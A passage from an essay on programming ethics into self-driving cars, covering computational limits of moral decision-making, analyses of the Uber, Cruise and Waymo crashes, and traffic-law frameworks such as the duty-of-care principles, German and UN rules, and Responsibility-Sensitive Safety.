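Winfield's robot had time for only about 30 simulations in each cycle. Stenseke asks how the amount of calculation grows as moral problems get bigger, regardless of the computer used. He starts with an imaginary machine that can instantly look up the outcome of any plan. To choose one of n actions, the machine needs only n look-ups. If it can combine actions, it has to check nearly 2ⁿ plans, and if the order of the actions also matters, the number of plans grows like n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Four actions give 15 unordered plans or 64 ordered ones. Twenty give about a million unordered plans or more than six billion billion ordered ones.

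Real machines also have to work out the outcomes. They can do this with a network of causes and effects, where each event's probability depends on other events. The calculation is quick for a simple chain of causes, but for an arbitrary network it is NP-hard, which means nobody expects any method to solve every large case in a reasonable time. Even approximating the answer is NP-hard in general.

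These results assume that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody had publicly proved it by late November 2026. At that time, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI might soon settle the question. Stenseke adds that many of the problems would probably stay hard even if P equalled NP.

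Programming a car to follow duties raises these difficulties too. For some of the logics that researchers use to express obligations, no algorithm can always tell whether a set of statements is consistent. If a duty depends on what other people will do, the car also has to predict their actions, which is difficult because they are predicting what the car will do.

Learning, which Stenseke links to virtue ethics, moves much of the work from the moment of decision to the training. One standard result gives a number of examples that is enough for a learner to find a good rule among N candidates, if one of them is exactly right:

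n = (1 ÷ ε) × ln(N ÷ δ)

Here ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance that the training fails. With a million candidates and both limits at 1%, about 1,840 examples are enough. Lowering the acceptable error rate to one in 10,000 raises this to about 184,000, which is still few for a company with a large fleet. But the guarantee covers only the average error over driving like that in the training data. If one moment in a million is an emergency, a car could meet this standard and still get every emergency wrong.

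Stenseke argues convincingly that "perfect moral machines are impossible", but this matters less for cars than it may seem. His results are about how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, and a car's problem is small. With 30 candidate trajectories and four people, the planner must calculate 120 risks. Stenseke acknowledges that hard problems are no great concern if they are sure to stay small.

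The car's problem is small partly because engineers limit the options it considers. A planner that could choose among 30 manoeuvres every tenth of a second would face about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible sequences over two seconds. The Munich planner avoids this by making each candidate trajectory one smooth curve for the whole two seconds. It finds the best of its candidates but may miss a better trajectory that isn't among them. How far a car may fall short of the best possible choice is partly a moral question, and Stenseke points out that even when a method guarantees a margin of error, someone must decide what margin is acceptable.

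### Which effects can a car ignore?

Before a machine can add up an action's effects, it has to know which effects to consider. This is a version of the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted to express in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. Philosophers later used the name for the broader puzzle of how anyone can ignore what is irrelevant without first considering it. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to remove its battery from a room containing a bomb. The bomb goes off while the robot is still proving that its plan won't change the colour of the walls. Its successor also runs out of time, because it is still sorting effects into relevant and irrelevant ones.

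Engineers avoid the puzzle by deciding in advance what to include. Winfield's robot models the hole, the other robots and the next 10 seconds. The Munich planner models the road users it has detected, their possible collisions with the car and the next two seconds. This is fast and probably the only practical method, but the planner leaves out anything not on the list. If the car swerves left and the oncoming driver avoids it by steering into a bus queue, the Munich planner would still rate the swerve a success, because it calculates risk only from collisions with the car itself. In a busy street, such knock-on crashes could easily matter more than the difference between 0.13 and 0.15.

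The time limit raises a deeper objection to consequentialism, which philosophers call the cluelessness objection. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that most of an action's consequences lie in the distant future, where nobody can foresee them. A crash delays hundreds of drivers, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born, and some of their descendants may do great good or great harm. If the right action is the one with the best consequences overall, it seems we can never know which action is right. Stenseke raises the same difficulty when he asks how far into the future a consequentialist machine has to predict consequences.

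Consequentialists often reply that unforeseeable effects give no reason to prefer one option to another. Either the cyclist or the pedestrian might have a great-grandchild who becomes a tyrant, so a planner can ignore that possibility and compare the injuries it can foresee. Lenman doubts that ignorance justifies treating the unknown effects as equal. But his doubt favours no option over any other, so it is little help to a car that must act within half a second. Stenseke also notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for judging actions, not as a strict procedure for making decisions. A driver who brakes for a child needs to look only a few seconds ahead.

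This reply works well for a single emergency but less well for writing the software, because a rule that a million cars follow also changes how people behave. These changes in behavior are much harder to forecast than a collision two seconds away, but some are partly foreseeable, so they don't obviously cancel out.

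## What do real crashes show about predicted and actual consequences?

So far, the evidence about forecasts has come mostly from simulations and recorded traffic. After a real crash, investigators can sometimes compare what the software predicted with what happened. Three crashes are documented well enough to make the comparison worth trying, though in varying detail: Uber's in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018; Cruise's in San Francisco in 2023; and Waymo's in Santa Monica in January 2026.

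### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done.

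| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Driving along the next lane or stationary, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
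| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Warning sound and gradual slowdown |

The sensors worked, and the radar detected her more than five seconds before the crash. The forecasts went wrong because the software discarded its record of an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Without that record, it could not project her movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from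 a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. She was walking to the right, so the car would have steered towards where she was going. The plan looked safe only because the car's software predicted that she would stay still.

The software recognised an emergency 0.3 seconds later, then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. That is a moral trade-off, since sudden braking endangers people in the cars behind. The concern was reasonable, because Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. But during the one-second delay, the car covered about 19 of the 22 metres left before impact.

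After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. This is like a cost function that gives every collision the same score regardless of speed. A planner that multiplied probability by harm would have braked hard to make the impact less severe.

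The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the design increased the harm. Tempe police calculated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it had started braking that hard 1.2 seconds before impact, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take hold, it would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39. On the illustrative injury curve used earlier, the harm would fall from about 0.85 to 0.19. Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Within that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

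Uber relied on the human operator to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the car did not alert her when the delay began.

The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse, but ordinary emergency braking would probably have saved her life. Uber has since changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake hard even when it can't avoid the collision.

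### San Francisco: moving off with someone under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation, the taxi hit her, stopped, then started moving again with her stuck underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

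The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical cause and found three software errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. Because of these errors, the car pulled over to the kerb when it should have made an emergency stop. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) thinks a human driver would probably not have moved the car.

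Pulling over is a sensible response to most minor crashes, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another one. But the software has to be very sure that nobody is trapped underneath. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping in the lane carries a 2% chance of a second crash with a harm of 0.3, for an expected harm of 0.006. If dragging a trapped person has a harm of 0.9, pulling over is worse once the chance that somebody is trapped exceeds about 1 in 150. The chance is far higher than that when the car has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer locate her.

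No moral theory discussed so far would recommend dragging the woman, but a planner that counts only the people it currently detects will make that choice. The software needed to keep a record that a person had been there.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise said one reason was that it had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged her. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

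The way this crash began is less unusual than it sounds. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a Waymo taxi that had already stopped, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In Dallas the following month, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Forecasts based on how people normally walk and cycle are little help just after another vehicle has hit someone.

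### Santa Monica: fast braking near a school

The Waymo crash is different because the car's emergency response seems to have worked well. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned into the next street with no one on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between that vehicle and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

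Police reported no injuries, but Waymo later told regulators that the child had minor ones, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo has not published the software's forecast of her path or the alternatives it considered. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB mentions a swerve or danger to anyone else.

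Waymo also says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the difference matters if the model is right. If the car and the human both braked at 8 m/s², the human starting to brake only about a quarter of a second later would account for this difference.

### Should the car already have slowed down?

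Waymo calls its imaginary driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". TechYes' *Waymo av safety study response time crash avoidance* describes it as never tired or distracted and always ready to react. The standard is demanding in that respect, since real drivers sometimes look at their phones.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the comparison starts too late. He says the model measures how a driver reacts once the child is visible, but not whether the driver should already have been going more slowly. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and he thinks a careful and competent driver would have expected a child to appear. He wants to compare the car with that driver.

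The speeds in Waymo's statement suggest that driving 2 mph slower could have prevented the crash. Braking at a given strength over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less before impact, a reduction of at least 17² − 6² = 253 in mph squared. At 15 mph, the square of the speed is only 15² = 225, so the same braking would have stopped the car just short of her. The 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the crash site.

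The same method works for the attentive human driver, whose braking reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 14² = 93. Had that driver slowed to 10 mph beforehand, the impact speed would have been the square root of 100 − 93, or about 2.6 mph. It would probably have been even lower, because a slower car also travels less far while its driver reacts. An attentive driver who had slowed for the school would therefore have hit at a lower speed than the Waymo did. These are rough calculations from rounded speeds, but they suggest that slowing by a few miles per hour beforehand would have helped as much as reacting faster.

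Koopman's objection seems right here, because slowing down outside a school at drop-off time adds a few seconds to a trip. In Waymo's defence, 17 mph was well below the 25 mph limit at that spot, and it is easy to say after any crash that the car should have been going more slowly. A car that crawled past every queue of traffic would be useless. Waymo's comparison can still be true, but it addresses a narrower question than the one most parents would ask.

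Waymo and Delft University of Technology have since developed another benchmark, the Reference Driver (ReD). TechYes' *Waymo reference driver model surprise avoid collision* describes it as a model of how human drivers make split-second decisions to avoid crashes. Particle News' *Waymo and TU Delft publish Reference Driver to model human precrash behavior* reports that it is also meant to recreate how drivers anticipate risks, and that outside experts want to stress-test it before they trust it. ReD could partly answer Koopman's objection, but only if the simulated driver slows down for a hidden child as well as reacting to a visible one.

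The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened investigation PE26001 on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. This is close to Koopman's question and bears on the legal duty of care. The investigation appears to be still open. A Reuters story of 9 November 2026, republished in Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions it without reporting an outcome. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary facts in March.

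### A simple rule about school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's self-driving cars repeatedly broke the rule on stopping for school buses, a clear traffic rule that one might expect them to handle more easily than an emergency. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is retracted.

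NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars were also designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With this method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car forward to let the bus pass. The earlier software had also been designed to avoid obstructing buses but had not caused this behaviour, so changing the prediction method was enough to make the cars break a traffic rule.

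Waymo's remedy was in effect a lexicographic ordering. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. But in Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

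The violations continued after the new ranking. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo was confident enough in its recent fixes to refuse a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. But by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, the latest on 12 January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

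On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, though the total is confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the causes of the later incidents are still unknown. They might have nothing to do with how the software ranks its aims, since a car could rank them correctly and still fail to recognise the stop arm.

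In another 2026 recall, NHTSA warned that Waymo's software might drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

This should worry anyone who hopes to program a moral duty as a strict rule. The school-bus rule is short and undisputed, and flashing lights trigger it. A duty not to shift danger onto someone who was safe depends on much harder judgments. Even if engineers wrote that duty correctly and ranked it first, the next update to the forecasting software could change when the car follows it.

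### Has a car had to choose between people?

None of these cases involved a choice like the one at the crossing. The right emergency response was to brake in Tempe and Santa Monica and to stay still in San Francisco, and a utilitarian, a deontologist and a contractualist would all have agreed. The moral decisions that mattered came earlier, when engineers decided how long to delay braking, whether to soften an unavoidable impact and how fast to drive past a school. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of self-driving cars' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for humans.

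Later crashes come only slightly closer to a choice between people. In Denver in August 2026, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). By braking, the Waymo did in a weak sense move risk from the pedestrian to the people in the car behind. But almost everybody thinks a car should yield to a pedestrian, and the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance. In October, a Tesla reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a motorway in Vallejo, California (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). Nothing in that account suggests that the car was choosing between people.

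Such choices may still happen. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. If none of those miles included a choice between people, a standard statistical rule would put the true rate below about one per 90 million miles, with 95% confidence. But nobody outside the company can check whether any did. The published reports describe what the car did and usually leave out the trajectories it rejected. A car that swerved away from a pedestrian and narrowly missed a cyclist might not appear in the crash reports.

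Three crashes also can't show how often forecasts fail. They are well known because something went badly wrong or because the victim was a child, while the many times a car predicted someone's movements correctly were not investigated. Uber's car was a test vehicle with software that is now more than eight years old. The crashes can't show which moral theory would produce the fewest injuries either, because the theories would have led to the same choice in each case.

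Regulators could make it easier to compare predicted and actual consequences by requiring companies to hand over, after every serious crash or near miss, the main trajectories the planner rejected and the risks it calculated for each person. The NTSB obtained part of this data for the Tempe crash, including the forecasts and the abandoned plan to steer right. An end-to-end model might not calculate a risk for each person.

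## Can traffic law and the duty of care settle the choice?

In Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica, people could judge the car by what a careful driver would have done. Some engineers think this standard also covers emergencies in which one person's safety conflicts with another's. If they are right, manufacturers only have to program cars to follow the law and don't need the moral theories.

### Driving as a social contract

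In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, including J. Christian Gerdes and engineers at Ford, start from the fact that everyone who uses a road puts other people at some risk. Legislatures and courts have gradually worked out how much risk is acceptable. The group treats the result as a social contract for driving, made up of the traffic code, court decisions and the instructions judges give to juries.

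Under this contract, every driver has a duty of care, which means taking reasonable care not to hurt other road users. The contract does not oblige drivers to bring about the best outcome for society, and D'Amato and colleagues find no such obligation in the traffic code or in appeal decisions. They hold that a driver who keeps to the contract has met both her legal and ethical responsibilities. A self-driving car takes on the driver's obligations under the contract, so it must take care towards each road user and may not breach its duty to one person to rescue another.

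The claim that drivers have no ethical duties beyond those in the law is the easiest part to doubt, since people can obey the law and still behave badly. It also differs from Scanlon's contractualism, which would reject a law that someone could reasonably object to. Gerdes argues more modestly, in an interview with Stanford HAI, that drivers who follow the rules expect to travel safely, and a car that swerves into one of them defeats that expectation. This argument works even if drivers do have further ethical duties.

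The law sometimes compares harms, which makes the legal claim less clear-cut. Courts may excuse a driver who breaks a traffic rule out of necessity. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". For this defence, Florida's jury instructions require, among other things, a real and imminent danger, no reasonable alternative, and a harm avoided that outweighs the harm caused. A human driver who swerved towards the cyclist at the crossing (C) might try it, since C had an expected harm of 0.13 and braking in the lane (A) had 0.36. D'Amato and colleagues exclude C by reading the law strictly, so that a better outcome never justifies breaching the duty to a third person. Choosing that reading is a moral decision, although it may well be a good one.

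### From principles to a planner

They turn the strict reading into four principles for the car's software:

- **Principle 0:** Keep a strict duty of care to each road user, and never breach it to resolve a conflict with someone else.
- **Principle 1:** Break a traffic rule only to avoid or soften an imminent collision, when no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying would do greater harm, and nobody else's safety suffers.
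- **Principle 2A:** Otherwise, obey every explicit traffic rule.
- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule calls for judgement, as in "when safe to do so", help traffic to move if this creates no unreasonable risk.

To apply these, the planner needs distances. The "duty of care envelope" is the smallest acceptable gap between the car and another road user, given their speeds, the road surface and what kind of road user it is. Inside it is the "collision envelope", which is close to zero but may include a margin for sensor error. When the planner predicts that someone will enter the collision envelope, it treats that person as the hazard and looks for a trajectory in this order:

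1. One that avoids the collision, keeps everyone outside the duty of care envelope and obeys the traffic code.
2. The same, except that the hazard may come inside the duty of care envelope.
3. One that avoids the collision by breaking the traffic code, brings nobody else inside the envelope, and ends lawfully or in a safe state.
4. If none of these exists, the hardest braking and steering that still keeps everyone else outside.

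At the crossing, braking can't prevent the car from hitting the pedestrian. Swerving left (B) would put the oncoming driver inside the envelope, and C would put the cyclist inside it. The planner therefore reaches the last step and chooses A without comparing the three options' expected harms.

However, the car doesn't always stay in its lane. In the group's example, a pedestrian steps into a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line and misses him. If a vehicle is coming, the car brakes in its lane and may also steer within it. If steering reduced the chance of hitting the pedestrian at the crossing from 0.9 to 0.6, the expected harm of A would fall from 0.36 to 0.24.

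Another useful rule is that a car that loses track of a hazard because of a sensor failure must assume the hazard is still there. If the software in Cruise's taxi had followed this rule, the taxi might not have driven off with a woman underneath it.

### Where reasonable care runs out

Suppose two pedestrians step out at once, and the car can steer only towards one or the other. Both are hazards already, so Principle 0 doesn't rule out steering towards either one to save the other. Comparing the severity of the collisions doesn't help much either, because the group counts any collision, however mild, as harm when it applies Principle 1.

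The size of the envelope is also unsettled. If C would pass the cyclist with a 1.5-metre gap, it breaches a 2-metre envelope but not a 1-metre one. If manufacturers chose different envelopes, one's car would swerve where another's would hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues point out that a larger envelope isn't necessarily safer, because it can rule out a manoeuvre that would have prevented the crash.

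Gerdes says the car should resolve the conflict with the person who created it. That principle fits when a pedestrian steps out on red, but the group applies the same procedure when the car itself caused the danger. A pedestrian who had done nothing wrong could then bear nearly all the risk, so fault can't be the reason for protecting the cyclist.

The group doesn't promise the best outcome in every case. A manufacturer could also add a rule for cases that traffic law and the duty of care don't settle, such as minimising expected harm among the people already in danger. The car would then need harm scores again, but only in a small share of emergencies, and people who weren't already in danger would have no reason to fear the calculation.

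A more political objection is that traffic law reflects the priorities of the people who wrote it. In many towns, pedestrians have to walk to a distant crossing so that drivers don't have to slow down, and anyone who takes the direct route is at fault. Programmers who treat these rules as a fair contract build that unfairness into the car, and hold children to a contract they never agreed to in any ordinary sense.

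There are two decent replies. First, the Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for American state traffic law, requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian or cyclist, regardless of its other rules, so a jaywalker still has a claim to protection. Second, cars that obey the law strictly make it easier to reform, which answers the worry that programming the law would freeze it. If a town lowers a speed limit from 30 to 20 mph, many human drivers will ignore the new limit, while self-driving cars programmed to follow it will slow down the same day. But until someone changes an unfair rule, these cars will apply it more consistently than human drivers did.

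### The German rules

The German government's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. The rules forbid any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender or physical condition in an unavoidable crash. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, although they accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. According to *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025), the commission wants software to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

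The line between offsetting victims and reducing injuries in general is hard to draw. Suppose engineers program the car to swerve whenever doing so lowers expected harm. At that point nobody knows who will be hurt, and the rule may lower everyone's risk. But when the car follows the rule at the crossing, it endangers a particular cyclist to protect the pedestrian. The ban on sacrificing uninvolved people seems to rule out C. Whether it rules out B is less clear, because the oncoming driver helps create traffic risks but has no part in this emergency.

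Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving of 2021 put some of this into law. As Hölzer summarises it, a car's accident-avoidance system must meet three demands:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

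The Act gives clear answers about a dog or a parked car, and about choosing between an old and a young pedestrian. It gives much less guidance at the crossing, because none of the three options depends on personal characteristics and the demand to reduce harm could support either swerve. The three demands also don't specify whether the number of people may count. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits Germany with taking the worldwide lead but refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

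### The United Nations and British rules

UN Regulation 157 is more specific. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car themselves but can ask a human to take over, and it was written for roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Hölzer lists its three conditions for swerving. The swerve must be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking, must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and must not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard. A car that applied these conditions at the crossing would probably choose A, because B has a 0.3 chance of hitting the oncoming car and C has a 0.2 chance of hitting the cyclist.

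The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new regulation is UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to enter into force about a month later, and they require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human and comply with traffic rules.

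A second text, a draft Global Technical Regulation, is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under the draft, as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when it can't avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed the second requirement. At the crossing, the two together favour A, because the swerves might cause a new collision. But the draft sets no numerical limits. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

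Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes a nearly identical UN standard, that of a "competent and careful human driver". When the British government called for evidence on its principles in the summer of 2025, it planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

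Before the Act, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. Some people they consulted thought all three were too low. The commissions also discussed equity in the distribution of risk, which matters because average risk can fall while one group's risk rises. If self-driving cars cut yearly deaths in a city from 100 to 70, but deaths among cyclists rose from 10 to 15, the cars would be safer than human drivers overall, but cyclists would still have good reason to complain. Hölzer likewise warns that a fall in crashes may simply shift risk from people inside cars to vulnerable road users.

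### Turning blame into a formula

None of these standards specifies how many metres a car should leave between itself and other road users. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017 to supply such numbers. RSS defines safe distances and the proper response when a gap becomes smaller than that. Under RSS, a car that follows both rules is not to blame for a crash, and if every car followed them, cars would not crash into each other.

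For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car's safe distance is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ (2·b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as possible (b_max), while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

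For two cars travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time ρ of 0.5 seconds, a at 3 m/s², b_min at 4 m/s² and b_max at 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 25 metres. If the engineers assume that the rear car will also brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to about 10 metres. The formula is exact, but choosing ρ, a and the two braking rates still requires a judgement about reasonable care. In city traffic, a 25-metre gap also makes other drivers more likely to cut in.

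D'Amato and colleagues say that the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the law requires, because Mobileye wanted a guarantee against collisions. RSS's rule for emergencies is close to theirs. The car must try to avoid people who break the rules, as long as it keeps its safe distance from everyone else. At the crossing, this again leads to A if both swerves would bring the car too close to someone.

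RSS also requires cars to be cautious where they can't see, so it addresses Koopman's question about whether the Waymo in Santa Monica should have been going more slowly. The answer depends on how fast the engineers assume a hidden child might run. Gerdes says RSS doesn't explicitly cover crashes the car can no longer avoid. He thinks it is fair for companies to say that they don't program trolley problems, and also fair to ask what their cars would do in one, since the car will do something whether or not anyone designed its response.

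### Should the car simply brake?

Hölzer argues for a simpler rule, that the car should brake by default in a crash. He reads both Regulation 157 and the German Act as allowing a swerve only if the car can foresee its outcome well enough. It usually can't, because other people may react unpredictably and some may be out of sight. Leaving the road adds dangers such as loose surfaces, obstacles and rolling over. He also thinks most dilemmas would begin with someone breaking the law, and finds it questionable to weigh law-abiding people's lives against the lives of those who caused the danger.

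He adds that the main philosophical support for letting a car swerve to save more people is the view that someone may turn the trolley, and that Thomson herself gave up this view for bystanders in 2008.

Hölzer says these views are his own and not necessarily those of his employer, Mercedes-Benz. But a braking default would suit a manufacturer, since it is cheaper to build than a system that compares injuries and probably easier to defend in court. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, and the crossing case is a fair test of it.

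On the invented figures, A has higher expected harm than either swerve. Hölzer says braking reduces risk because it minimises uncertainty, but the car can be very sure that it will hit the pedestrian if it brakes. A would have the lowest expected harm only if the chance of hitting the oncoming car were above 0.82, instead of the forecast 0.3, and the chance of hitting the cyclist were above 0.58, instead of the forecast 0.2.

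Errors nearly that large may be more common than they sound, because a planner that compares many swerves tends to pick one whose harm it has underestimated. Suppose 30 swerves all have a true expected harm of 0.40, and the planner's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the 30 estimates will be about 0.20 on average. The car would then swerve, because 0.20 is well below the expected harm of 0.36 from braking, even though every swerve is actually worse. This seems to me the strongest reason to favour braking, and Hölzer doesn't give it.

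The remedy is to have the car swerve only when that is clearly better than braking. A car that brakes and hits a pedestrian when it could have swerved into an empty lane has failed by almost any standard, and it may also have broken the law. California's jury instructions, which D'Amato and colleagues quote, include "swerving or altering his course" in a driver's ordinary care where that would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision. A braking default is therefore defensible only if it allows swerves that endanger nobody else, which brings it very close to the Ford and Stanford principles.

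### Why legal language is hard to program

In a 2025 paper on German and European law, Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair argued that regulation of automated vehicles "needs to speak to code, not to humans". Hölzer draws on this paper. Lawmakers write for human readers, who fill in gaps with common sense. A car's planning software works with incomplete perception and probabilities, so someone has to translate each legal phrase into numbers. Sütfeld and colleagues think the phrases allow so many translations that the present rules hardly limit what a car does.

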